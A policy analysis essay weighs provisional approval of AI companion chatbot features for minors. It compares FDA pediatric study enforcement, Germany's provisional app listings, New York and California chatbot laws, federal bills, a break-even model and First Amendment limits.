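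The FDA's letters about late pediatric studies have had little effect. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, examined 137 studies that the FDA required for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Sixty-five had fallen behind schedule at some point, and the agency sent letters about nine of them. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter.

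A longer run of letters gives a slightly better picture. From 2015 to 2023 the FDA sent 100 of them, covering 122 requirements, a median of 6.8 years after approving the drug. By the time researchers checked, companies had submitted or fulfilled 25 of the requirements, the FDA had released companies from 13, and 58 were still late. In their replies, companies most often blamed study design or enrolment, and many gave no explanation. Because the letters go to the worst cases and there is no comparison group, these figures cannot show how many of the 25 companies would have submitted or fulfilled without a letter.

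Until this year, the FDA had little legal power to act after sending a letter. It could treat the drug as "misbranded" and seek an injunction or seize stock, but it could not fine the company. According to Karst, an amendment enacted on 3 February 2026 allows fines and even criminal penalties if the company has shown "a lack of due diligence". The FDA must first send a letter, wait 45 days and consider the reply.

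The law still bars the FDA from withdrawing a drug on the grounds that its maker failed to study it in children. Congress probably ruled this out because withdrawal would take the drug away from adults who depend on it. This concern applies less to chatbots, because a company can switch off a feature for users under 18 and leave it on for adults, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat. This works only if the company can tell which users are under 18.

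Karst also describes a possible loophole. Generic drugs are exempt from the paediatric requirement, so a company could seek approval for a generic copy of its own drug, have the original approval withdrawn and keep selling the copy under the old brand name. Karst knows of no company that has done this. A software company could do something similar far more cheaply by renaming a feature or moving it to another app. A law on companion features would therefore need to tie the outstanding study requirement to the function and its owner instead of the product name.

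### Germany's provisional listing

In Germany, doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe certain health apps, called *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (DiGA), and the statutory health insurers pay for them. Most of these apps treat a diagnosed condition such as depression, back pain or obesity. The scheme is based on a 2019 law, and the first apps became available in autumn 2020.

The main public account of the scheme comes from the national association of statutory health insurers, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), which pays for the apps and wants stricter rules. An app's maker applies for a listing to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), which has three months to check data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence that the app improves patients' health or care. If the evidence is sufficient, BfArM lists the app permanently.

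If the benefit is still unproven, the institute can list the app provisionally. The maker then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to prove the benefit. If the maker fails, the institute is supposed to remove the app. This rule is the nearest existing equivalent to an expiry date for a companion feature.

The provisional route is open only to lower-risk apps. European law sorts medical devices into risk classes, and an app in class IIb, the highest class the German scheme admits, must prove its benefit before it can be listed. Lawmakers who wanted to copy the German model would first have to decide how risky a companion feature for minors is, and a chatbot that 14-year-olds confide in about suicide would be hard to describe as low-risk.

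Provisional listing also differs from conditional drug approval because it concerns payment. The app already has European certification as a medical device, and insurers stop paying for it if it is removed from the list. No insurer pays for a teenager's chatbot, so a regulator could not end a companion feature by stopping reimbursement.

### What became of the provisional apps

By the end of 2025, the institute had listed 74 apps. Fourteen had proof from the start and went straight to permanent listing. The other 60 entered provisionally.

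| Outcome for the 60 provisional apps | Number | Share of all 60 | Share of the 50 decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became permanent | 34 | 57% | 68% |
| Removed | 16 | 27% | 32% |
| Still pending | 10 | 17% | – |

Of all the provisional apps, 57% have proved a benefit, or 68% if the pending ones are left out. The comparable figure for American accelerated approvals is 81%. One in five of the 34 successful apps kept its listing only with a narrower scope.

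One of the ten pending apps, the migraine prevention app sinCephalea, has since failed. A court decision led to its removal on 22 January 2026. Counting it brings the success rate to 34 out of 51, or 67%.

The rate has been falling as more cases close. In a conference poster from the consultancy IQVIA, *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare*, Stefanova, Skowron and colleagues counted 38 decided apps by the end of February 2025, 74% of which had become permanent. Comparing this with the insurers' figures for December suggests that only about half the apps decided in the following ten months succeeded. Failures surface later than successes here too, and some of the pending apps have probably used up most of their time.

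Stefanova and colleagues attribute only one removal from the listing to an incomplete study. They attribute six to insufficient evidence of benefit after the institute had reviewed the data, and four to the maker's own request. Some of those four makers may have expected a bad result. Still, most German makers produced results within two or three years, while American drug makers had completed only a quarter of their paediatric studies after five years.

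The deadline probably explains part of this, since a maker that misses it stands to lose its income from insurers. App trials are also quicker than drug trials, because a maker can enrol patients online and measure symptoms by questionnaire after a few weeks or months. Trials of companion features would have that advantage only when measuring short-term outcomes.

The quality of the evidence is uneven. In a foreword to the manufacturers' annual report, the president of the BfArM writes that makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised trials, so such trials are feasible for software. The foreword also cites a 2025 review of 23 published studies, which found that they varied widely in design, outcomes and duration and might be biased.

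Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults. The manufacturers' *DiGA-Report 2025* (Meskendahl and Bachmann) mentions only three apps listed for minors during the whole period, and insurers report an average user age of 47.

### Overruns, free pricing and unpaid refunds

Some apps have stayed provisionally listed beyond the 24-month limit. Germany's most expensive app reached 29 months in 2025. The institute removed sinCephalea in October 2024, after exactly 24 months, because it saw no proof of benefit. The maker won an interim court order that put the app back on the list, where it stayed until January 2026. Insurers went on paying the maker's price of €690 throughout.

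Such delays are expensive because a maker sets its own price for the first 12 months, whether or not it has proved a benefit. Prices so far have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40. The average was €544 in the latest year, compared with €227 for the 40 prices since negotiated with insurers or set by an arbitration board. Makers and insurers have agreed on price caps, but the caps are calculated from the makers' own prices and don't apply to apps that rely mainly on artificial intelligence.

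A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but insurers cannot negotiate it until the trial period ends, so they keep paying the higher price and claim back the difference later. If an app fails, the price after the first year is usually zero, and the maker must repay everything it received from the thirteenth month on but keeps all its first-year income. Insurers spent nearly €8 million on first-year use of apps that were later removed.

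Makers do not always pay the refunds. By the end of 2025, nine had declared insolvency, including the maker of sinCephalea, which could owe more than €10 million. GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that over €25 million in claims for removed apps is at risk.

During a provisional year, a companion company would gain teenage users and their conversations, though not insurers' money, and no later decision could take that gain back. The company might also be insolvent by the time a fine was due. A regulator could guard against that by requiring a deposit at the start, which the company would lose if it failed to deliver the study.

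Advertising is another weak point. Some makers promote provisionally listed apps as having clinically confirmed effectiveness before the institute has finished assessing them. Companies would be even more tempted to tell parents that the government had approved a provisionally released chatbot.

### The dispute over the provisional route

The insurers want to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. GKV-Spitzenverband argues that insurance contributions should pay only for apps with a proven benefit, not support businesses. The AOK, a large group of insurers, made the same demand in August 2026. APOTHEKE ADHOC's *AOK fordert Verbot von Rezeptservices* reports that the AOK also wants a compulsory test period and for patients to pay part of the cost.

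Manufacturers reply that the scheme works. Meskendahl and Bachmann cite the 34 successes among 50 decided apps as evidence that the trial year promotes innovation, and they blame rising regulatory demands for the small number of new apps, only six in 2025. They also call the early studies that makers submit for provisional listing "a very robust indicator" of a real benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of about one in three. *Stellungnahme DiGA-Bericht 2025 des GKV-SV*, a response from the medical technology association BVMed, makes a fairer point in objecting to the insurers' description of the provisional apps as lacking proof, because their makers have usually collected data before they apply.

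Much of the insurers' case concerns prices, and changing the pricing rules could address that while keeping the provisional route. The SVDGV, the manufacturers' association, has itself drafted a separate "trial price" for apps that apply for provisional listing after May 2028. A harder problem is that nobody knows whether the 34 successful makers would have run their trials without income from a provisional listing. If not, the provisional route gave Germany 34 treatments it would otherwise lack, but if so, Germany paid for early access to apps of which a third did not work.

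The innovation argument is weaker for companion features. The companies behind the most popular chatbots are large and already have teenage users, so they do not need provisional release to pay for a study.

From April 2027, German makers will also have to send the institute regular data on how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. Insurers and manufacturers both oppose this as bureaucracy that will teach them little. Usage and satisfaction are also the easiest figures for a chatbot company to collect, but a teenager who depends on a chatbot would score high on both.

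### Mental health software for young people

Two public bodies have tried conditional schemes for software that supports young people's mental health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to use. In 2023 it recommended several online programmes of cognitive behavioural therapy for children and young people with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood. The programmes are guided self-help, in which a trained practitioner supports the child. NICE issued the recommendation as an early value assessment, which lets the health service use the programmes while their makers collect more evidence. NICE does not license products, so it cannot take a programme off the market if it performs poorly.

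Utah went further with AI in December 2024, when its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with ElizaChat, a local company whose app talks with teenage students about their wellbeing. This "regulatory mitigation" agreement exempts the company from certain rules in return for safeguards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company must have a protocol for passing severe cases to a trusted adult. The agreement also gives the company 30 days to correct the problem if the app strays into conversations that legally require a licensed therapist.

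The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *ElizaChat* adds that the app reaches participating school districts in phases. Parents must consent, and the app must disclose that it is AI and keep within limits on the topics it discusses. The company must report regularly on performance, safety and outcomes to the office, which oversees the pilot with the state's licensing division.

These safeguards would suit a provisional release of companion features, but the terms of Utah's agreement with ElizaChat are different. The company gets relief from a licensing rule, and neither description mentions a controlled study or a deadline for the company to prove a benefit. The state's page gives no results from the pilot. Regular reports may show how often the app detects a student in distress and how quickly an adult responds. To learn whether the app helps students, Utah would have to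 compare them with similar students who do not have it.

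## Choosing between a ban, an audit duty and provisional approval

American legislators have so far either banned certain companion chatbot features for minors or required companies to assess their own products and hire auditors. Provisional approval would be a third option. The case for it depends on how existing laws treat features whose effects on teenagers are still unknown. One such feature is a chatbot's memory of past conversations, which New York and California treat differently.

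### New York's barred features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits providing twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" to users under 18.

Four of the twelve have few defenders. They cover output that promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; output that encourages secrecy or discourages a child from seeking help; sexually explicit material; and output that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

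Seven more concern the companion relationship. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, mislead children about being a machine, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It also may not use personal matters the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The last category lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship.

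The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, including ChatGPT. A company may offer the barred features only to users whose age it has checked, and it cannot rely on a user's own claim to be an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version of the bill because its definition covered homework tools and accessibility apps. The final text exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a homework helper that also chats is still covered. The Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who doubts that it is clear "where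 ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". With a maths tutor, for example, praise for a correct answer might count as flattery, and a pupil's trouble with fractions might count as a personal matter that the tutor has to forget overnight.

The law has no procedure for a company to show that a barred feature helps children. The attorney general can add features to the list, but the text gives no power to remove them. As written, the law also has no exemption for studies, so a company could not offer memory features to New York teenagers even in a controlled trial with their parents' consent. The ban therefore blocks research within the state that might justify relaxing it.

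### California's risk assessments and audits

California's first statute on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to keep a protocol for conversations about suicide. When they know a user is a minor, companies must also give a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

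Governor Gavin Newsom signed a successor, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that it replaces the provisions for minors with much more detailed ones. It applies to any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, whatever its maker designed it for, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. A company that identifies and excludes minors escapes most of the duties. A company that admits them must meet a series of deadlines, which appear in the statute as reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a bill-tracking page:

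- From 1 July 2027, before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must assess the risk of harm to children and take reasonable steps to reduce it.
- By 1 January 2028, it must test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety controls.
- By 1 January 2029, or before first release if that is later, an independent auditor must check that the company complies. Audits then recur every two years, and also before any substantial modification that the company's own assessment shows to be riskier for children.

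Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032, which probably spares most specialist companion apps.

No official has to approve anything before release. The company judges its own risks, and the auditor reports on whether it has adopted and followed the required policies. The law requires only one test with children, which is about finding the controls. The harms to assess are physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A slow loss of friendships would count only if it became severe, so a company could pass every audit while its chatbot left teenagers lonelier.

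Earlier drafts of the bill were stronger. Legislative digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show that it once imposed a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. Auditors would have sent their reports to the attorney general, who would have published an annual account of them starting in 2028. Under the final law, the attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report only for cause, and the public gets a high-level summary.

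SB 1119 requires a fresh assessment after each substantial modification, which it defines as an update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. A provisional approval scheme would need a similar rule for deciding when a company has changed a feature so much that the old evidence no longer applies.

### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationally and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. Civil liberties groups think the bill's language is too broad, The Record reports in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from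 interacting with AI*.

Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a rival bill in June, the SAFE KIDS Act, which sets out a framework for child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim introduced another, the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0*, which sorts chatbots into three tiers. Educational chatbots would have the lightest duties. Chatbots whose main purpose is companionship could not keep any memory of earlier conversations with a minor. Minors could use chatbots that offer therapy or something like it only under the supervision of a licensed professional.

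Under the CHAT Act 2.0, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would study how the second and third tiers affect self-harm, emotional dependency and exploitation. But the bill sets no deadline for the study, and no company's permission to operate depends on the result. The agency would also look only for adverse outcomes, so it could miss a benefit if memory helped some lonely children.

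None of these bills appears close to passage. In June the House passed a wider child-safety package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that many senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee advanced four competing proposals in August, some covering chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". On 9 October the two chambers still disagreed about the duty of care (Roll Call, 2026, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*).

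States have considered nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Ambrose opposes blanket bans because they would cut children off from beneficial tools, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This argument depends on being able to tell which tools are beneficial, but neither New York nor California requires the studies that would establish it.

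### Approval before release, recall for the rest

*From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings policy brief by the law professor Bernstein (2026), proposes regulating companion chatbots much as the United States regulates drugs and medical devices. Software now counts as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would base the test on the software's impact, so a chatbot that affects children's health would need approval even if its maker sold it as entertainment.

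Bernstein describes three layers of harm. Chatbots lack guardrails against suicide, violence and sexual content. Their makers use simulated emotion and flattery to keep people talking. Chatbots may also replace the awkward, sometimes unpleasant interactions with other children that teach adolescents social skills. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

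Approval before launch does nothing about the chatbots that children already use, so Bernstein treats recall as the more urgent tool. A regulator, which could be the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, could order a harmful product off the market until its maker made it safe. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, which Bernstein attributes to regulators' power to order them. Carmakers already carry out some recalls by remote software update, and a chatbot company could disable a feature the same way. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as the hours children spend with a chatbot. Bernstein answers the objection about cost by noting that companies already collect such data for their own purposes.

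On this account, bills such as the GUARD Act are recalls. A company could redesign its product and bring it back, just as drug makers can resubmit a failed application. More than a third of FDA drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

The comparison works for a whole product but less well for a feature. A company could offer its chatbot to New York teenagers again if it removed the memory, persona and expressions of affection, but the chatbot would no longer be a companion. A carmaker can fix the brakes on a recalled car, but the New York law gives companies no way to repair a simulated friendship and resubmit it. Bernstein's own scheme does, since a company could in principle prove that a companion feature is safe.

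The proposal is still stricter than conditional approval because it has no provisional stage. A company would need evidence on displaced friendships before launch, which takes the longest to gather. Bernstein objects that all users are currently test subjects. A provisional release would have the same fault, although someone would at least be recording the results.

The three things Bernstein asks companies to demonstrate all concern the absence of harm, so a feature that helped no one could pass. Drug regulators also require companies to show a benefit.

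The approaches differ most clearly in how they would treat a feature like memory.

| Approach | Memory of personal matters for minors | Who checks, and when | Required study of effects on minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's S9051B | Barred | Attorney general, after a violation | None |
| California's SB 1119 | Allowed, usually with a parent's permission | The company before release, an auditor later | None |
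| CHAT Act 2.0 (bill) | Barred where companionship is the main purpose | Federal Trade Commission and states, after a violation | One by a federal agency, with no deadline |
| Bernstein's proposal | Allowed once approved | A regulator, before release | By the company, before release |
| Provisional approval | Allowed for a limited time | A regulator, before release and at the deadline | By the company, after release |

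### Are lonely teenagers like patients without options?

Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat a serious condition and improve on the available treatments. If a companion feature met the same two tests, the drug precedent would support releasing it early.

Bernstein cites figures from the US Surgeon General that link poor social connection to a 26% higher risk of premature death, 29% more heart disease and 32% more strokes. Americans aged 15 to 24 spent roughly 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2024. Bernstein uses these figures against companion chatbots, but a defender could cite them as evidence of a large need that families, schools and clinics are failing to meet. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when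 they were sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A teenager whose school has no counsellor and who will not talk to a parent may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot.

There is also a little evidence of benefit. In one study of students who used the companion app Replika, 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, but the effect may have mattered a great deal to those students.

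The first argument against provisional approval is that waiting for evidence does less harm here than it did with HIV drugs. A person with advanced HIV in 1988 could expect to die before an ordinary trial ended. A lonely 14-year-old who waits two years for a companion feature loses two years of possible comfort, which is a real harm but rarely fatal. The Surgeon General's figures concern risks that build up over a lifetime. Other help exists, such as crisis lines, counsellors and the guided online therapy that NICE recommended in England, although many teenagers cannot easily get it.

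The teenagers with the greatest need may also be the most at risk. Bernstein cites early research in which young people with weak social skills were the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the real encounters that would help them improve. Other research found some benefits from moderate use, but more loneliness and lower wellbeing with heavy, long-term use. These findings do not establish whether heavy use causes these problems, since lonelier people may simply use chatbots more. But if the teenagers with the greatest need are also the most vulnerable, that need cannot by itself justify a weaker standard of evidence.

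A drug with accelerated approval also reaches only people with a diagnosis, and only if a doctor prescribes it. A companion feature on a general chatbot reaches every teenager who opens the app, lonely or not. Only a third of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey had used AI for any social purpose, such as friendship or emotional support. The unmet need could justify early access for a defined group, perhaps pupils whom a school counsellor refers and then follows up. Utah's agreement with ElizaChat and the supervised third tier of the CHAT Act 2.0 come close to that. Such a scheme would need its own safeguards, because the company would hold very sensitive data about which children are lonely.

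I would not stretch the argument to all minors.

### A break-even calculation

A legislator could set the drug rationale aside and ask whether early release would do more good than harm on average. That depends on how likely the feature is to be good and how long a bad one would stay in use.

Let *p* be the probability that the feature is good for teenagers, *b* the benefit per year if it is, and *h* the harm per year if it is bad. *T* is the planned length of the study in years, and *D* is the overrun. If the regulator makes everyone wait for the study, teenagers go without a good feature for *T* years, so early release gains *bT*. If the feature is bad, early release exposes them to it until the study ends and the regulator acts, which costs *h*(*T* + *D*). Early release is worthwhile on average when

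*p* × *bT* > (1 − *p*) × *h*(*T* + *D*)

or, rearranged,

*p* > *h*(*T* + *D*) / (*bT* + *h*(*T* + *D*)).

Any time the study runs over schedule counts only toward the loss. This assumes that a company that cannot sell until it finishes its study will finish on time, while one that is already selling may not.

Suppose benefit and harm are equal and the study takes two years. If it finishes on time, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 2), so release is worthwhile when the feature has more than a 50% chance of being good. If the study runs three years late, the threshold rises to 5 / (2 + 5), or 71%. Such a delay is realistic, since the FDA has extended its deadlines for paediatric studies by an average of 2.9 years.

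| Yearly harm compared with yearly benefit | Study on time | One year late | Three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% | 43% | 56% |
| Equal | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| Twice as large | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Five times as large | 83% | 88% | 93% |

Among cases with a known outcome, makers have proved a benefit for 81% of American accelerated approvals and 67% of Germany's provisionally listed apps. If the stakes were equal and the study came three years late, the drugs would meet the threshold and the apps would not. Companion features are probably less likely than either to be proved beneficial, because the drugs and apps had to produce some early evidence to qualify, and most companion features have none.

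### What the calculation leaves out

Many products that fail are useless but harmless. Suppose a feature has a 40% chance of helping, a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of harming, with benefit and harm again equal. Early release then gains 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, and loses 0.2 × (2 + *D*), so it is worthwhile if the study runs less than two years late. This result is more favorable to early release than the table suggests.

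The threshold should be based on the overrun for bad features, which is probably longer than average. Cancer drugs that failed took longer to be withdrawn than successful ones took to convert to full approval, and a company that suspects its feature is harmful has the most to gain from delay. Using the average overrun in the formula would therefore set the threshold too low.

The formula also treats harm as a steady yearly amount that stops when the feature does. That does not describe a suicide or a 13-year-old's missed practice at making friends. Withdrawing a feature can be painful for users. Bernstein notes that adults in relationships with AI companions have reacted with great distress when companies changed a chatbot's personality. If ending a bad feature does as much harm as one more year of its use, the threshold in the three-year case rises from 71% to 75%. The number of users may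 also grow, which would make the later years more harmful than the early ones.

The calculation also leaves out the value of what the study teaches, which can change the answer. It compares early release with waiting and assumes that the study happens either way, but under a permanent ban like New York's, the study may never happen. If a good feature would serve teenagers for ten years, the gain from releasing it is 10*b* instead of 2*b*. Compared with a ban, the threshold with a three-year overrun is 33% instead of 71%, and with no overrun it is 17%.

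The best argument for provisional approval over a ban is that it would show how a feature affects minors, but there may be a way to learn this while exposing fewer of them. A legislator could keep the ban and exempt supervised trials, which would expose perhaps a few thousand teenagers with their parents' agreement, instead of millions. Provisional approval is better only if companies would refuse to run such a trial without sales, or if a trial could not show how the feature works in ordinary life. The largest chatbot companies can afford a trial, but small ones might need the income from sales.

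The case for provisional approval is much clearer when it is compared with California's rules. SB 1119 lets a company keep offering an unproven feature for as long as it complies. Teenagers benefit equally from a good feature under either system, but provisional approval ends the harm from a bad one after *T* + *D* years, while the audit system can let it continue indefinitely. Provisional approval is therefore better however likely the feature is to be good, apart from the cost of the study and the chance that a flawed study removes a good feature or keeps a bad one. Adopting it would make the law stricter in California but looser in New York.

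### Different routes for different features

A legislator can choose different routes for different items on New York's list. A ban suits conduct that can be judged without a follow-up study, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to hide self-harm from adults. An audit suits duties where the right conduct is already known but companies may not follow it, such as referring a suicidal child to a crisis line.

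Provisional approval is worth considering for features that could plausibly help or harm minors, if a study could determine which. Memory is the clearest candidate. It might let a chatbot detect that a child has mentioned the same bully for three weeks, or it might deepen a dependence that the child would otherwise outgrow. A stable persona and unprompted questions about feelings are similar. Deliberate flattery is a weaker candidate because it is hard to name a benefit that a company would try to prove.

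From July 2027, many Californian teenagers will be able to use a chatbot with memory if a parent agrees, while New York teenagers will not. Researchers could compare the two groups, but families who turn memory on will differ from those who do not, and the states' other rules also differ. A trial that assigned memory at random would show its effects much more clearly, but neither state has asked for one.

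## The legal power to withhold or withdraw a chatbot feature

No American regulator can require a company to get permission before offering minors a chatbot with memory, or order it to run a trial of the memory feature. A legislature would have to create these powers, and courts would then decide whether the First Amendment's protection of speech allows them.

### What a statute would have to supply

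The statute would begin with a covered class of features, described by function instead of product name, such as storing personal details between sessions.

The law must also make it illegal to offer a covered feature to minors without approval, and set a deadline for makers of features already in use to apply or switch them off for minors. The resulting backlog could be large. When Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, the FDA had to review more than 3,000 drugs already on sale, which took decades.

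The standard of proof determines who must prove what, and which comparison they must use. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a user as harmed if they end up worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A company allowed to choose its own comparison would probably pick whichever made its companion look less harmful.

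Regulators would need the power to order new studies and to see the raw data, because a company's own summary would not reveal research it had suppressed. *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, by Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, cites a press report that Meta suppressed research on possible risks to young users of its virtual reality devices.

Finally, the statute must make a missed study deadline sufficient grounds for withdrawal. If the regulator had to prove harm first, it would need the study that the company had failed to deliver.

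### Why device law reaches few companions

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA infers that intent mainly from what the company says in its labels and advertising. In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

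Companion companies mostly avoid claims that would subject their apps to medical regulation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps, quotes marketing that promises to improve "mental well-being" or provide "solace", neither of which names a disease. Replika asks new users about their mental health, which a regulator could cite as a sign of medical intent, but this is weaker evidence than a claim to treat depression.

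The boy whose mother sued Character.AI had talked to a character that presented itself as a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). But users of the app can write their own characters, so the company could argue that it did not make such a claim.

Bernstein would regulate software by its impact rather than its intended use, and argues that this would broaden regulators' view of which software has health implications without expanding the FDA's authority. Bernstein points out that regulators began treating standalone software as a possible medical device in 2013. But that change kept the intended-use test, which is in the statute, so the FDA cannot drop it on its own. The FDA tried something similar with tobacco in 1996, when it claimed authority over cigarettes because nicotine affects the body. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the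 agency that power in 2009.

Even if Congress agreed, a test based on effects would be very broad, since social media, video games and sad novels all affect how teenagers feel. It would also be circular, because the regulator would have to show an effect on health before it could demand the study that measures the effect. And a company could not tell before launch whether it had to apply. Knox and colleagues also define companions by what they do for the user, regardless of the designer's intention, and their examples range from ChatGPT to talking stuffed animals for three-year-olds. A definition that broad suits research better than licensing. Listing the covered functions in the statute would avoid these problems, but the list would miss functions that companies invent later.

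### Which body could run it

The powers that exist today over a companion feature sold as entertainment are these.

| Body | Approval before release | Company records | New studies | Removing a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | None without medical intent | None | None | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None | Can demand them | Only as a term of a settlement or order | After a violation, or by settlement |
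| New York attorney general, from January 2027 | None | Can demand them in an investigation | None | Through a court, after a violation |
| Utah's AI policy office | None | From companies that sign an agreement | Only if the company agrees | None, beyond ending the agreement |
| A new agency | Whatever its statute grants | Same | Same | Same |

The FDA knows how to judge a trial, but its record with paediatric studies shows that this expertise does not guarantee that a trial gets done. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has more experience with chatbot companies. Nguyen and colleagues, all former federal officials, note that the FTC has opened a study of chatbots acting as companions. It can demand reports on what a company already knows, but this power does not let it order an experiment. It can remove a function through a settlement, as in 2023, when the pharmacy chain Rite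 Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

State attorneys general have been the most active. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Bernstein wrote in May that no authority existed to recall an AI companion. New York has since created part of that authority with a new law whose penalties include shutting a chatbot down.

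A state will probably act first. New York's legislature, for example, could let the state health department exempt approved trials from the ban on memory. This would require no federal law, and people who understand research would make the decision. But it would cover only New York's teenagers, and companies might decide that one state was not worth the expense.

### A licence to speak

American courts distinguish between punishing speech afterwards and requiring permission beforehand, which they call a prior restraint and presume unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law and set rules for any such scheme. A censor could hold a film back only briefly, had to go to court to keep it back, and had to prove that the film was unprotected.

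Under conditional approval, the company has to apply and prove its case, and the regulator may take months to decide. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech and the scheme is a licence to produce them, it would almost certainly fail in court. Drug approval doesn't raise this problem because a drug is not speech.

Courts would be more likely to uphold a scheme that did not consider what the chatbot expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit requirement for large park events did not have to follow the *Freedman* rules because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say there, though they did have to follow clear standards. A rule on how long software may keep a child's disclosures seems closer to the park permit requirement than to the film censorship in *Freedman*.

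### What Garcia decided

The lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, raised the question of whether chatbot output is speech. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida granted the companies' motions to dismiss in part and denied them in part. At that stage a judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the court made no findings about what caused the death.

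*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, summarizes Judge Anne Conway's order claim by claim. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The companies had compared it with video games and other protected media, but in her view they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She let Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, invoke its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed, including claims against Google.

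Courthouse News reported that Conway had said language models "are not speech", but in the passage it quoted she only declined to decide the question. Her order left open whether the output is speech, how strictly a court should review a law that restricts it, and whether the app was defective. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that the parties had settled, so no later ruling in that case will resolve these questions.

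Critics of the order think chatbot output is obviously speech. A post on Eric Goldman's blog argues that stringing words together is speech, and that the real question is who the speaker is. The free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that the court had broken with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government determine what AI may say. On the other side, Columbia Journalism Review draws on the argument of the computational linguist Emily Bender and colleagues that a language model strings words together by probability, with no intent to communicate.

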